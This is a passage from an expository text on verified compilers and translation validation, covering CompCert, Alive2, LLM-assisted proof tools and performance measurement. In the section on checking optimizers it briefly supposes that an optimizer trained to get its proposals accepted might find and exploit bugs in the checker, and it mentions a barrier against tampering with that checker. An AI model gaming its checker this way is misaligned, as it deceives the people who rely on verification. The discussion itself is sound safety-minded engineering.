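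Small passes are also easier to prove correct. An early version of CompCert assigned registers, moved values to and from memory and arranged function calls in a single pass. Splitting that pass in two made the proofs simpler overall. Leroy found that many routine translations, which textbooks treat as obvious, were surprisingly difficult to prove correct, so the optimizations were not always the hard part.

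### Choices that need no proof

The proof in the constant-propagation example requires every recorded constant to be right, but it doesn't require the analysis to find every constant. If the analysis had recorded "unknown" everywhere, the new program would have been identical to the old one, and the proof would still have held. CompCert relies on this when its analysis doesn't settle within a fixed number of rounds. The pass then records "unknown" everywhere and changes nothing.

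Inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code, involves a similar choice. If we have proved that inlining any call preserves behaviour, the compiler can choose which calls to inline based on function size, on measurements of earlier runs or at random. A bad choice can make the program slower or larger, or make compilation fail, but it cannot change what the program does.

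The rule for choosing is a policy, and the proof covers only the mechanism that carries out the choice. This matters for self-improvement because the policy can change without a new proof. The policy could even be a neural network whose choices nobody can prove correct, as long as it can only choose among proved transformations. When an AI agent worked on the Lean port of CompCert in 2026, it revised the rules for assigning registers, among other improvements, and the correctness theorem Wang and colleagues had established still held.

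### Checking an untrusted register allocator

Programs in CompCert's middle stages can use as many temporary variables as they like, but a PowerPC processor, CompCert's first target, has only 32 registers for whole numbers. The register allocator assigns each variable to a register or, if there are not enough, to a slot in memory. Variables can share a register if the program never needs both values at the same time. Consider this code:

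```
a = x + 1
b = a × 2
c = b + x
return c
```

The program does not use a after the second line, so b can reuse its register. But x needs its own register, because the third line still reads it. A variable is called live at a point if the program may still read its current value.

CompCert builds a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that must not share a register. Choosing registers then means colouring the graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Finding the best colouring is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and compilers use heuristics instead. CompCert's heuristic is written in OCaml, and nobody has proved it correct.

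A small validator, proved correct in Rocq, checks each colouring. It confirms that the two ends of every edge have different registers or slots, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go to registers of the right kind. If a check fails, compilation stops. The proof covers any colouring the validator accepts, so Leroy never had to reason about how the heuristic works. Checking a colouring is also much easier than finding a good one.

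The simulation relation for this pass is less obvious than the one for constant propagation. We might require every variable to have the same value as the register assigned to it. This already fails after the second line above, where the shared register holds b while the old program still has the previous value of a. Let R(r) be the value of variable r, φ(r) the register or slot assigned to it, and R′ the values in the new program. The relation that works is

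R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r that is live at this point.

The variable a is no longer live, so its value doesn't matter. Although register allocation was decades old, Leroy had never seen this condition stated explicitly in the compiler literature.

Tristan used the same approach for two more advanced optimizations, one that reorders instructions and one that moves computations to places where they run less often. A validator can also check the output of an entire compiler that nobody has proved correct.

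### Effort and speed

Leroy estimated that the first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines were the compiler, 10% defined the semantics of the languages, and 76% were the proof. The part of CompCert 3.17 that Wang and colleagues ported has 149,038 lines, about three and a half times as many.

Much of the proof carries over to new processors. When Leroy adapted the second half of CompCert to ARM processors, 76% of the original lines did not depend on the processor. The port took about three weeks, and separating the processor-specific parts took three more. CompCert now also supports RISC-V and 64-bit ARM, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026).

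Users can check that the published proof still matches the compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers compile its code with CompCert. Rocq rechecks the proof each time someone builds the compiler from source, and the developers avoid CompCert extensions that the proof does not cover.

In 2009 Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC G5 processor. The 17 test programs included encryption, sorting, text compression and a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light. He didn't use standard benchmark collections because they used features of C that CompCert didn't yet support.

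| Comparison with GCC | Speed of CompCert's code, on average |
|---|---|
| No optimization | More than twice as fast |
| Level 1 | 7% slower |
| Level 2 | 12% slower |

Individual programs varied widely around these averages. Compared with GCC at level 2, CompCert's code took about 54% longer on AES encryption but 30% less time on a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. The figures show that a proved compiler could produce code nearly as fast as an ordinary compiler's while using mostly textbook optimizations, but they date from 2009 and do not show how CompCert compares with current versions of GCC. Compilation took at most about twice as long as with GCC at level 1, because CompCert does not search for proofs while it compiles.

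### What random testing found

A proof that a compiler is correct implies a prediction that we can test. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith's programs avoid undefined behaviour, so if two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

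In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Many of the bugs were in the middle end, which does most of the optimizing. It accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, according to the University of Washington notes.

CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x), where 1 && x is 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, so the result should be 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. The bug was in the part of CompCert that reads C code and makes its implicit number conversions explicit, which the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs there, and CompCert's main developer extended the proof to these conversions in response.

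Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce the instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, caught the error. The researchers also found a few programs that made CompCert crash, which its theorem does not rule out.

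Csmith's developers found no middle-end bugs in CompCert, although they had found them in all the other compilers they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence because they had designed Csmith to find middle-end bugs. But Csmith did not yet generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the test provides little evidence about those features.

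### What the proof leaves to trust

The bugs in CompCert were all in places that the proof's assumptions would lead a reader to check. The theorem covers the translation from a tree that represents the source program to a similar tree for the assembly code. The parser that builds the first tree is outside the proof, as are the assembler and the linker, which joins separately compiled pieces. Leroy points out that it's hard even to define correctness for a parser, because the meaning of a program's text is normally just the meaning of the tree that the parser builds from it.

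We also have to trust the tools that produced the compiler. Rocq translates CompCert's code into OCaml, and an OCaml compiler turns that into a program. A bug in either could make the running compiler differ from the one in the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines such weak points in detail, including how CompCert calls unproved code during compilation. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists several more. For example, unproved code expands some operations, such as copying a block of memory, into instructions. CompCert's output must also follow the same conventions for passing values between functions as any libraries compiled with other compilers.

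Leroy considered Rocq itself the least worrying part of the trusted base and the semantics of the languages perhaps the most delicate. A valid proof can miss a bug if its description of the machine is incomplete. For example, Axon, a newer compiler proved correct in Lean, used a processor register called x18, which programs must leave alone on some systems. Its machine model described what the hardware does, and the hardware allows any program to use x18. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that testing exposed the bug and that a correctness proof could easily have missed it.

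The theorem does not cover properties outside observable behaviour, such as memory use. CompCert's proof assumes unlimited memory, but the compiler may move variables from registers to the stack, so the compiled program can need more stack space than the source suggests. It may then run out of space and crash, even though the proof is correct. Leroy suggests calculating the required space from the compiled code, which is fairly simple if the program doesn't use recursion or function pointers.

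The 2009 theorem also does not cover threads that share memory. The semantics treats evaluating an expression as a single step, but the compiled program may take several instructions to do it. Another thread can change the memory between those instructions and cause behaviour that the source program does not allow.

Observable behaviour does not include running time, and this can matter for security. Suppose a program checks a password by comparing every character, even after it finds a wrong one, so that the time taken reveals nothing about the password. A compiler could make the comparison stop at the first wrong character. The program would give the same answers and the correctness theorem would still hold, but an attacker could work out the password one character at a time by measuring response times.

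## How can an untrusted optimizer be checked one run at a time?

A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program, but only for that compiler. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code and hundreds of active contributors, and nobody has proved it correct. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed instead to run the compiler and then prove that the code it produced correctly implements the source program. The proof covers only that run, so nobody has to reason about how the compiler works.

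Their first validator checked a compiler that did no optimization. A later tool checked C code generated from higher-level specifications. Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel point out in *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages* that proving a code generator correct "freezes" its design, because any later change can break the proof. Validation leaves developers free to change the code generator.

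### A validator for GCC

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC. The validator compares the program before and after each pass and tries to prove that both versions make the same function calls and return the same results, with the same memory contents each time. Here is a simplified version of one of Necula's examples:

```
before:   for i from 0 to n − 1:
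              a[i] = g × i + 3

after:    r = 3
          for j from 0 to n − 1:
              a[j] = r
              r = r + g
```

The new loop replaces a multiplication with an addition. The simulation relation is i = j and r = g × i + 3, so both loops write the same number to the same place. After one more pass, i becomes i + 1 and r becomes r + g = g × (i + 1) + 3, so the relation still holds.

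This proof assumes that writing to a[i] never changes g. A write past the end of the array could change g, but C leaves such writes undefined, so GCC ignores the possibility. The validator has to make the same assumption, or it would reject many of GCC's ordinary optimizations.

Necula wanted to leave GCC unchanged, so the validator infers the simulation relation rather than having the compiler supply it. It first guesses which branches in the two versions correspond, using clues such as the functions called along each path and the serial numbers GCC gives to instructions. It then turns the required relation into equations and tries to prove them. A wrong guess usually produces equations the validator cannot prove, causing a false alarm.

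Necula tested the validator on GCC itself and on the Linux kernel. When GCC compiled its own 5,909 functions, the validator failed to prove 0.01% of the equations for instruction scheduling and 3.2% of those for loop optimizations. A single unproved equation raises an alarm, and for some optimizations the validator raised false alarms in about 10% of functions. Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it.

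The validator also caught two known bugs in an older version of GCC. One was in loop unrolling, where the validator raised three false alarms along with the real one on a program of only 100 lines. The whole validator had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly as many as a single GCC pass.

### Proving once or checking every time

The University of Washington notes compare the two approaches by timing, scope and cost. The table adds what happens when something changes or fails.

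| | Proving the optimizer | Checking each run |
|---|---|---|
| When | Once, before release | After every compilation |
| What the proof covers | Every program | One program and its optimized version |
| Main cost | Expert work on the proof | Computing time on every run |
| If the optimizer changes | Someone may have to repair the proof | The same checker still works |
| If the proof fails | The optimization has no guarantee | The compiler keeps the old code for that run |

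Tools can also prove individual rewrite rules correct. PEC, from 2009, does this for rules with placeholders for arbitrary code. One such rule moves the last pass of a loop to just after the loop. PEC proves this rule correct for any loop body, provided the loop runs at least once and the body does not change the counter or the limit. The compiler can then apply the rule wherever those conditions hold, without another equivalence proof.

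When a check fails, the compiler can simply keep the code it started with:

```
new = optimize(old)
if check(old, new):
    return new
else:
    return old
```

If we have proved that `check(old, new)` is true only when `new` refines `old`, then anything this procedure returns is correct, regardless of how `optimize` works. In practice, we also need a time limit in case the optimizer never finishes, and a barrier that stops it from tampering with the checker.

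The validators that Tristan built for CompCert come with such a theorem, checked in Rocq. A proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved optimizer for the code it accepts. Necula's validator has no such proof, so a bug in it could let a wrong translation through. Necula argued that it would still be much easier to inspect than GCC. It is about a tenth of GCC's size and only has to recognize valid transformations, whereas GCC must also select which ones to use.

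As with superoptimizers, the proposals can come from anywhere, even a neural network or a program that nobody understands. But the checker limits how much we gain. If an optimizer finds a useful transformation that the checker cannot prove correct, the program stays unchanged.

The case for proving the checker correct gets stronger as the optimizer improves. An ordinary compiler bug is unlikely to coincide with a bug in the checker, but an optimizer trained to get its proposals accepted might find bugs in the checker and learn to exploit them.

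### The same check in chip design

Chip designers routinely use this approach. An engineer describes a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a network of logic gates and optimizes it. An equivalence checker then compares the result with the original. For example, the optimizer might replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which needs three gates, with a AND (b OR c), which needs two. The checker gives both circuits the same inputs and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which produces 1 only if they differ. A solver then determines whether any input can make the XOR gate produce 1.

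A chip also has registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. The checker pairs the registers of the two circuits and proves that if all the pairs agree at the start of a cycle, they also agree at the end. This is a simulation relation in which every step is one clock cycle. The logic between registers normally contains no loops, so each check is finite. Checking becomes harder if the optimizer moves registers, because they may no longer pair up, or if the circuits multiply numbers in different ways.

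### What correctness means in LLVM

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM's intermediate language that needs no changes to the compiler. The validator compares a function before and after optimization and, like CompCert's theorem, requires refinement rather than equivalence.

LLVM has more than one kind of undefined behaviour. Dividing by zero is undefined immediately, so anything may happen from then on. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 or more places gives different results on ARM and Intel processors. In LLVM, such a shift produces a special value called poison. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and behaviour becomes undefined only if the program uses the poison in certain ways, such as to decide which branch to take.

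The milder rule lets the compiler move a shift out of a loop, even if the program might never have reached that shift, because an unused poison value does no harm. The compiler generally cannot move a division out this way, because dividing by zero could crash a program that would otherwise have worked.

Refinement requires the following for every input:

| What the old function does | What the new function may do |
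|---|---|
| Has undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any other value, without undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, without undefined behaviour |

Alive2 compares the contents of memory in a similar way.

Under these rules, a rewrite that looks obviously correct can be wrong. LLVM used to replace "if x then y, else false" with "x AND y". The two agree for all ordinary values of x and y. But if x is false and y is poison, the first expression returns false without using y, while the second returns poison, so the new expression does not refine the old one.

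### The solver query

Alive2 represents each variable as a value and a bit that records whether it is poison. Some LLVM programs can also be nondeterministic. For example, reading uninitialized memory can give a value called "undef", which may be different each time the program uses it, so x + x can be odd if x is undef.

Let N stand for the choices made by the old function and N′ for those made by the new one. Alive2 looks for an input I and a result O that make this formula true:

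(∃N′. new(I, N′) = O) and not (∃N. old(I, N) ⊒ O)

Here old(I, N) ⊒ O means that O is an allowed replacement for the old result. The formula is true if the new function can produce a result that no choice by the old function would permit. If the solver proves that no input can lead to such a result, the new function refines the old one. These queries can be harder than a superoptimizer's because the solver must rule out every choice the old function could make. Alive2 therefore splits the query into simpler ones, such as whether the new function can return poison when the old one doesn't.

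Alive2 checks loops by unrolling them a fixed number of times, so its result for a function with loops covers only runs that stay within that limit. Most optimizations need at least two copies of the loop body. An optimization that turns 32 iterations into one vector operation needs at least 64 copies, so that the check covers two iterations of the new loop.

### What Alive2 found and missed

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's test suite and found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from bugs in Alive2 or tests designed to fail in that setting. They reported 47 bugs, of which LLVM's developers and the Alive2 team had fixed 28 by 2021. The existing tests had missed these bugs because they compare the text of the optimized code with what a developer expected, and the developer could be wrong.

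One bug involved adding four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, with an addition that produces poison if a signed result overflows. LLVM computed a + c and b + d together with one vector instruction and then added the results. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. In the new version, a + c is 200, which exceeds the maximum of 127, so the result is poison. The fix was to use additions that wrap around, which give the right answer in any order.

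Sometimes the problem was the definition of the language. LLVM's manual was vague about what happens when a conditional expression involves poison. At least five rules were possible, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Parts that were each correct by their own rule could still produce wrong code together. Lopes and colleagues worked with LLVM's developers to settle such questions, which led to eight changes to the manual.

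They also used Alive2 while compiling five applications, including the database SQLite and the compression program gzip. The solver had one minute and one gigabyte of memory per query. The table totals the results for all five, counting a function once for each optimization pass, or group of passes, that changed it.

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved within the loop limit | 5,364 | 22% |
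| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time | 5,472 | 22% |
| Out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Used features Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

Most of the violations came from the faulty AND rewrite. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

A compiler that accepted only the proved changes would have rejected almost four out of five. Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 to find bugs, so they tried above all to avoid false alarms. Alive2 does not report a bug if the possible violation depends on a feature it only approximates. A proof gate has to reject the change in such a case.

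Alive2 can miss bugs too. It found 29 of 36 known bugs chosen at random. Five of the seven it missed involved function calls that modify local variables in memory, which Alive2 wrongly treated as impossible. Another needed about 65,000 loop iterations, and the last involved an infinite loop. While developing Alive2, the team also found six bugs that could make the solver Z3 give wrong answers.

Alive2 checks only transformations within LLVM's intermediate language. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues apply translation validation to the next stage, where LLVM produces code for 64-bit ARM processors.

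### Language models fill in the proof

A language model can attempt some of the proofs that a solver can't finish. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that produces a Lean proof for each transformation. An ordinary program first writes out the theorem and most of the proof's structure. It splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour or poison can arise, and proves the routine ones. The language model, GPT-5.5, fills in the rest, usually by showing that two expressions are equal or that the new code introduces no poison.

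At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for an input on which the transformation fails. If the model finds one, an ordinary program turns it into a Lean proof that the transformation is wrong. Lean's kernel checks both kinds of proof. For correctness proofs, Trivet also has safeguards, similar to those of Ye and colleagues, against extra axioms and altered programs.

Lean can also prove statements about loops without unrolling them. In one example, the old program first computes x = n/a, rounding down, and then counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The new program computes n/(a × b) directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 5, the old program starts at 33 and subtracts 5 six times, and the new one computes 100/15, which also rounds down to 6. If q is the number of subtractions so far, the invariant is

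q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each pass adds 1 to q and reduces ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so the sum stays the same. When x is smaller than b, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. The model has to find this invariant and prove that none of the arithmetic overflows.

Of 148 transformations taken or adapted from LLVM's public repository, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Half of the 148 applied to numbers of any width, so one proof covers 8-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Alive2 can check only one width at a time.

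Trivet proved all 30 of the correct transformations with a fixed width and no loops, while Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. This comparison favours Trivet because Liao and colleagues chose half of these cases for being hard for solvers. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. One hard case was (x/y) × y ≤ x for 32-bit numbers, where the division rounds down. Alive2's solver expands the division and multiplication into operations on single bits, which hides the simple algebra, and it ran out of time after two hours. Trivet finished in under six minutes.

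The one unsettled case replaced a loop, which adds x to a total n times, with the multiplication x × n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this counterexample in five attempts.

Without the prepared structure, the model proved 47 of the 60 correct loop-free transformations instead of all 60. On those 47, the structure cut the average cost of a proof from $13.23 to $1.47. Trivet handles only integer operations and does not yet cover memory or floating-point numbers. The only loops it supports are simple ones that the new program replaces with loop-free code.

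### From C to Rust

Translation validation can also compare programs in different languages. Many organizations want to move old C code to Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and language models can do the translation. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that checks the result. It compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, and an AI agent tries to prove in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version. One language model writes the program and another writes the proof, but neither has to be trusted because Rocq checks the proof.

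The two languages often store the same data differently. A C program may refer to an array by the address of its first element, while Rust's usual growable array also stores its length and capacity. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract list. If both programs sort their arrays, the proof only has to show that both lists change in the same way. Kim and colleagues proved in advance the parts of the argument common to all translations, so the agent works only on the part specific to each program.

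In tests on translations of 519 C programs, which averaged 13.3 lines, R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven. Excluding the seven failures, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The medians were lower, at 13.0 minutes and $1.09, because a few programs were very expensive. One with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31.

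Only three of the 26 counterexamples revealed wrong translations. In one, the C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number. For a text of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length wraps around to 3, so the C program copies three characters and continues. The Rust version tries to copy the whole text and stops with an error. Few testers would try a text of over four billion characters.

The other 23 were false alarms. In these cases the C program had undefined behaviour, usually from integer overflow, so any behaviour in the Rust version was acceptable. But the C compiler had already given the undefined operation a definite result, and R2C2 required the Rust program to match it.

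The guarantee depends on Rocq's kernel, the formal description of LLVM's language, and R2C2's models of library functions. Kim and colleagues wrote descriptions of 49 Rust library functions, and R2C2 assumes that the real functions behave as described. To extend the result from the intermediate code to the original C program and the final machine code, we also have to trust the compilers.

Larger programs take much longer to check. Kim and colleagues also validated a translation of a 312-line image-compression library. The proofs took 12.6 hours for the function that reads image files and 7.0 hours for the function that writes them.

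## Does the proof also show that the new program is faster?

An equivalence proof usually shows only that the new program gives the same results as the old one, so someone has to measure or predict its speed separately. CompCert's theorem, for example, would still hold if every compiled program ran a thousand times slower.

Standard semantics leave out running time partly because it is hard to describe. Reading a value takes a few cycles if it is in the nearest cache, a small fast memory inside the processor, and often hundreds if it is in main memory. Processors also speculate: they guess which way a branch will go, start working on that path, and discard the work if the guess is wrong. *Facile* (Abel, Sharma and Reineke, 2023) points out that some of these factors can't be known from the code alone. For example, whether a value is in the cache may depend on the program's input, and arithmetic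 on some floating-point numbers very close to zero can take longer than usual.

### Predicting speed from the code

Optimizers therefore rely on a cost model, a rule that assigns each program a predicted cost. Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* that superoptimizers generally use a semantics to prove programs equivalent and a separate cost model to choose among them.

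The simplest way to estimate a program's running time is to count its instructions. STOKE adds up their typical delays, which at least distinguishes a division from an addition. But modern processors run several instructions at once. Four additions that don't depend on each other may finish in a single cycle, while four that each need the previous result take four cycles, yet adding up the delays gives the same estimate for both.

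Throughput predictors try to account for this. They estimate how many cycles a processor needs, on average, for each repetition of a basic block, a piece of code with no jumps into or out of its middle. One of them, llvm-mca, simulates the processor using descriptions from LLVM. *Ithemal* (2018) instead trained a neural network on measured running times. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, compared such tools on Intel's Skylake processors with a very simple formula:

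cycles = max(n/4, r/2, w)

Here n is the number of instructions, r the number of memory reads and w the number of memory writes. Skylake can decode four instructions and perform two reads and one write per cycle. A block with 12 instructions, 4 reads and 4 writes should take max(3, 2, 4) = 4 cycles, because the writes are the bottleneck. The formula beat several far more complicated tools, including llvm-mca.

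Some of the error was in the measurements. Almost 20,000 of the published running times were shorter than the processor's limit on memory instructions allows. The tools also used different definitions of "repetition." One short sequence took 3.44 cycles per repetition when Abel and Reineke placed copies of it end to end, but only one cycle per pass in a loop, even though the loop needed an extra jump instruction. Inside the loop, the processor could reuse instructions it had already decoded.

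Abel and Reineke corrected the benchmark and built uiCA, a detailed simulator. They had to work out many of the processor's properties by experiment because Intel does not document them. The table gives average errors on Skylake.

| Predictor | Original benchmark | Corrected, copies end to end | Corrected, loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula (adjusted for loops) | 17.21% | 17.28% | 10.03% |
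| llvm-mca | 27.91% | 15.61% | 12.01% |
| Ithemal | 9.51% | 8.28% | 13.66% |
| uiCA | – | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| Facile | – | 0.69% | 1.08% |

An optimizer mainly needs to know which of two programs is faster. The rank correlations for the blocks placed end to end imply that, ignoring ties, llvm-mca misorders about one pair in seven and uiCA about one in a hundred.

However, uiCA takes about 105 milliseconds per block, so it can assess fewer than ten candidates a second, far too few to guide a random search like STOKE's. Facile is nearly as accurate as uiCA and almost a hundred times as fast as Ithemal, which takes about 10 milliseconds per block. Much like the simple formula, Facile calculates a separate limit for each part of the processor and takes the largest.

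The predictors' errors are this small only when every value is in the nearest cache, the processor predicts every branch correctly and nothing interrupts the program. The predictors also cover only short blocks of code. A prediction for a whole program would have to account for everything they leave out.

### How measurement misleads

Timing both programs on a real machine avoids the errors of a model but introduces others. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, asked whether GCC's optimization level O3 makes programs faster than level O2. They varied two details that ought to be irrelevant: the total size of the environment variables (text settings that Unix passes to every program) and the order in which the linker joins a program's compiled pieces.

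For the benchmark program lbm, changing the size of the environment turned a 12% slowdown from O3 into a 9% speedup. For perlbench, another benchmark, O2's running time divided by O3's ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 across 33 link orders. Repeating a run with the same settings gave nearly the same result each time, so more repetitions would not have exposed the problem.

Unix loads the environment into memory before the stack, so a longer environment moves the stack. This changes how the program's variables line up with the processor's caches and buffers. Fixing the stack's starting address removed the effect for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

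Averaging over all 12 benchmark programs did not solve the problem either, since the average speedup still varied by 7% between setups. Mytkowicz and colleagues also reviewed 88 recent papers with experimental evaluations. The median reported speedup was 10%, and none of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

To remedy this, they randomized the setup. They timed perlbench with every combination of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, 484 setups in all, and compared the two distributions. O3 made the program 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

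Ordinary timing noise can also look like a speedup. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by the developers of PIE, a project on making programs faster, who timed 500 pairs of identical compiled programs. The mean apparent speedup was 1.12-fold, and in the top 5% of pairs it reached 1.91-fold. Noise can push a mean of ratios above 1 even if it favours neither program. If one run takes twice as long as the other, the ratio is either 2 or 0.5, and those average 1.25. An optimizer that times many candidates and keeps the one that looks fastest makes the error worse, because it selects for lucky measurements.

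Ye and colleagues therefore used paired trials. They restricted the programs to one processor core, let them warm up, and set the number of repetitions before timing began. They then ran nine pairs of trials, alternating which program went first, and required the outputs to match. The speedup was the old program's median time divided by the new one's. Alternating the order keeps a gradual change in the machine's speed from favouring one program, and the median limits the effect of a single interrupted run. They averaged speedups across functions with the geometric mean, so a function that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast average to 1.

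This care was necessary because the median speedup on the standalone functions was 1.117-fold, about as large as the spurious speedup in PIE's experiment. But the protocol did not deliberately vary memory layout, so a new program whose code happens to fit the caches well could have that advantage in all nine trials.

### When a proof can cover cost

To prove something about a program's cost, we need a semantics that includes cost. This is easiest when the cost is simple by design, as on Ethereum, a network whose computers all run the same small programs. Users pay for computation in a unit called gas, and the language's rules set a price for each instruction. A program can double a number by pushing a 2 and multiplying, which costs 3 + 5 = 8 gas, or by duplicating the number and adding, which costs 3 + 3 = 6 gas.

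*Formally Verified EVM Block-Optimizations* (Albert et al., 2023) presents a checker, proved correct in Rocq, for optimizations of code without jumps. The checker runs the old and new code on symbols instead of numbers, simplifies the results and compares them. If the instructions have fixed gas prices, adding up those prices is enough to show that the new code is also cheaper. But gas is a price, not a running time, so this doesn't prove that the new code is faster. Ethereum's developers have also changed the prices several times, so a saving may hold only for one version of the rules.

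The CerCo project built its C compiler for the 8051 microcontroller because the chip's timing is predictable. It has no caches or speculation, and each instruction takes a fixed number of cycles. The compiler tracks each stretch of source code through to machine code, adds up the cycles and attaches the total to the source. Programmers can then prove limits on running time by reasoning about the C program. On a processor with caches, the same instructions can take longer on one run than on another, so a fixed total would not be exact.

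Stack space is easier to bound than time because it doesn't depend on caches. The compiler decides how much space each function needs. If a function needs 32 bytes and calls two others in turn, which need 48 and 16 bytes and call nothing, the total is 32 + max(48, 16) = 80 bytes. In *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs* (2014), Carbonneaux and colleagues extended CompCert so that limits proved about a C program also hold for its compiled code. This closes the gap left by CompCert's assumption of unlimited memory, but a bound on space doesn't show that the program is fast.

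Makers of aircraft and cars use worst-case execution time analysis to show that a program always meets its deadline. An analysis tool finds an upper limit cᵢ on the time that each block i can take, and limits on the number of times xᵢ that it can run. It then maximizes

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ

over all the paths that the program's structure permits. If the tool can't show that a value is in the cache, it has to allow for the value being in main memory. The result depends on a model of the particular processor, on limits for every loop, and usually on the assumption that no other program interferes. The limit may be far above the typical running time. A new program with a limit of 80 microseconds that usually takes 60 is slower in practice than an old one with a limit of 100 that usually takes 40.

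Improvement theory compares two programs directly. Moran and Sands developed a version in *Improvement in a Lazy Context* (1999) for lazy languages, which compute a value only when the program needs it. Let C[M] be a larger program that contains the fragment M. Then N improves M if, for every such C:

if C[M] finishes in n steps, C[N] finishes in at most n steps.

Because this must hold in every surrounding program, we can replace M with N anywhere without adding steps. These are steps of an abstract machine, which has no caches and counts every step equally. Marcus Hutter's theoretical problem-solver, which searches for programs with proved time bounds, also counts steps on an idealized machine.

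Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, describe a library that brings such reasoning to Lean. In CSLib, a computation can return its result together with a cost, and running two computations in sequence adds their costs. The programmer inserts a "tick" wherever the cost should rise by one. In the library's merge sort, each comparison has a tick, and the theorem is that sorting n items costs at most

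n × ⌈log₂ n⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For eight items, this is 24 comparisons. A separate theorem states that the output is correctly sorted.

This model assigns no time to splitting the list or building the new one. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a user could place the ticks wrongly. If the user forgot the tick on comparisons, Lean would accept a proof that merge sort takes zero time. The complexity proof for *Efficient CHAD* (2023), written in the proof assistant Agda, has a similar limit. According to comments in its code, it concerns complexity, not absolute performance.

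### Proving that a choice is nearly the best

A proof can also cover how well an optimizer chooses. Shyamsunder (2026), in *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics*, proved such a result in Rocq for inlining, which copies a function's code into the places that call it. Inlining removes the overhead of the calls, but the copies take up space in the instruction cache.

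In Shyamsunder's model, each function call in the program uses certain cache lines, depending on whether the compiler inlines the call. If x calls use line r, the line delays each of them by aᵣx + bᵣ. The optimizer goes through the calls and switches a call between inlined and not inlined whenever that would reduce the call's own delay. It stops when no single switch would do so.

A switch can lower one call's delay and still make the program slower. Suppose call A is on a line with a constant delay of 5, and call B is alone on a line where each call's delay is 2x, with x the number of calls on that line. The total delay is 5 + 2 = 7. The optimizer moves A to B's line because this lowers A's delay from 5 to 4, but B's delay rises from 2 to 4, so the total rises to 8.

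The procedure must still stop eventually, because each switch lowers another quantity, called the potential, by exactly as much as it lowers the switching call's delay. The potential is the sum of the delays that the calls on each line would have if they arrived one at a time. In the example, it falls from 5 + 2 = 7 to 2 + 4 = 6. All delays are whole numbers, so each switch lowers the potential by at least 1, and it can't fall below zero.

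When the optimizer stops, the total delay is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. Since the best choice may be to inline nothing, this limit does not rule out a result slower than the original program, even within the model. The model also ignores the calls that inlining saves and the further optimizations it makes possible, and it covers only functions that contain no further calls to inline.

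### From a better bound to a faster program

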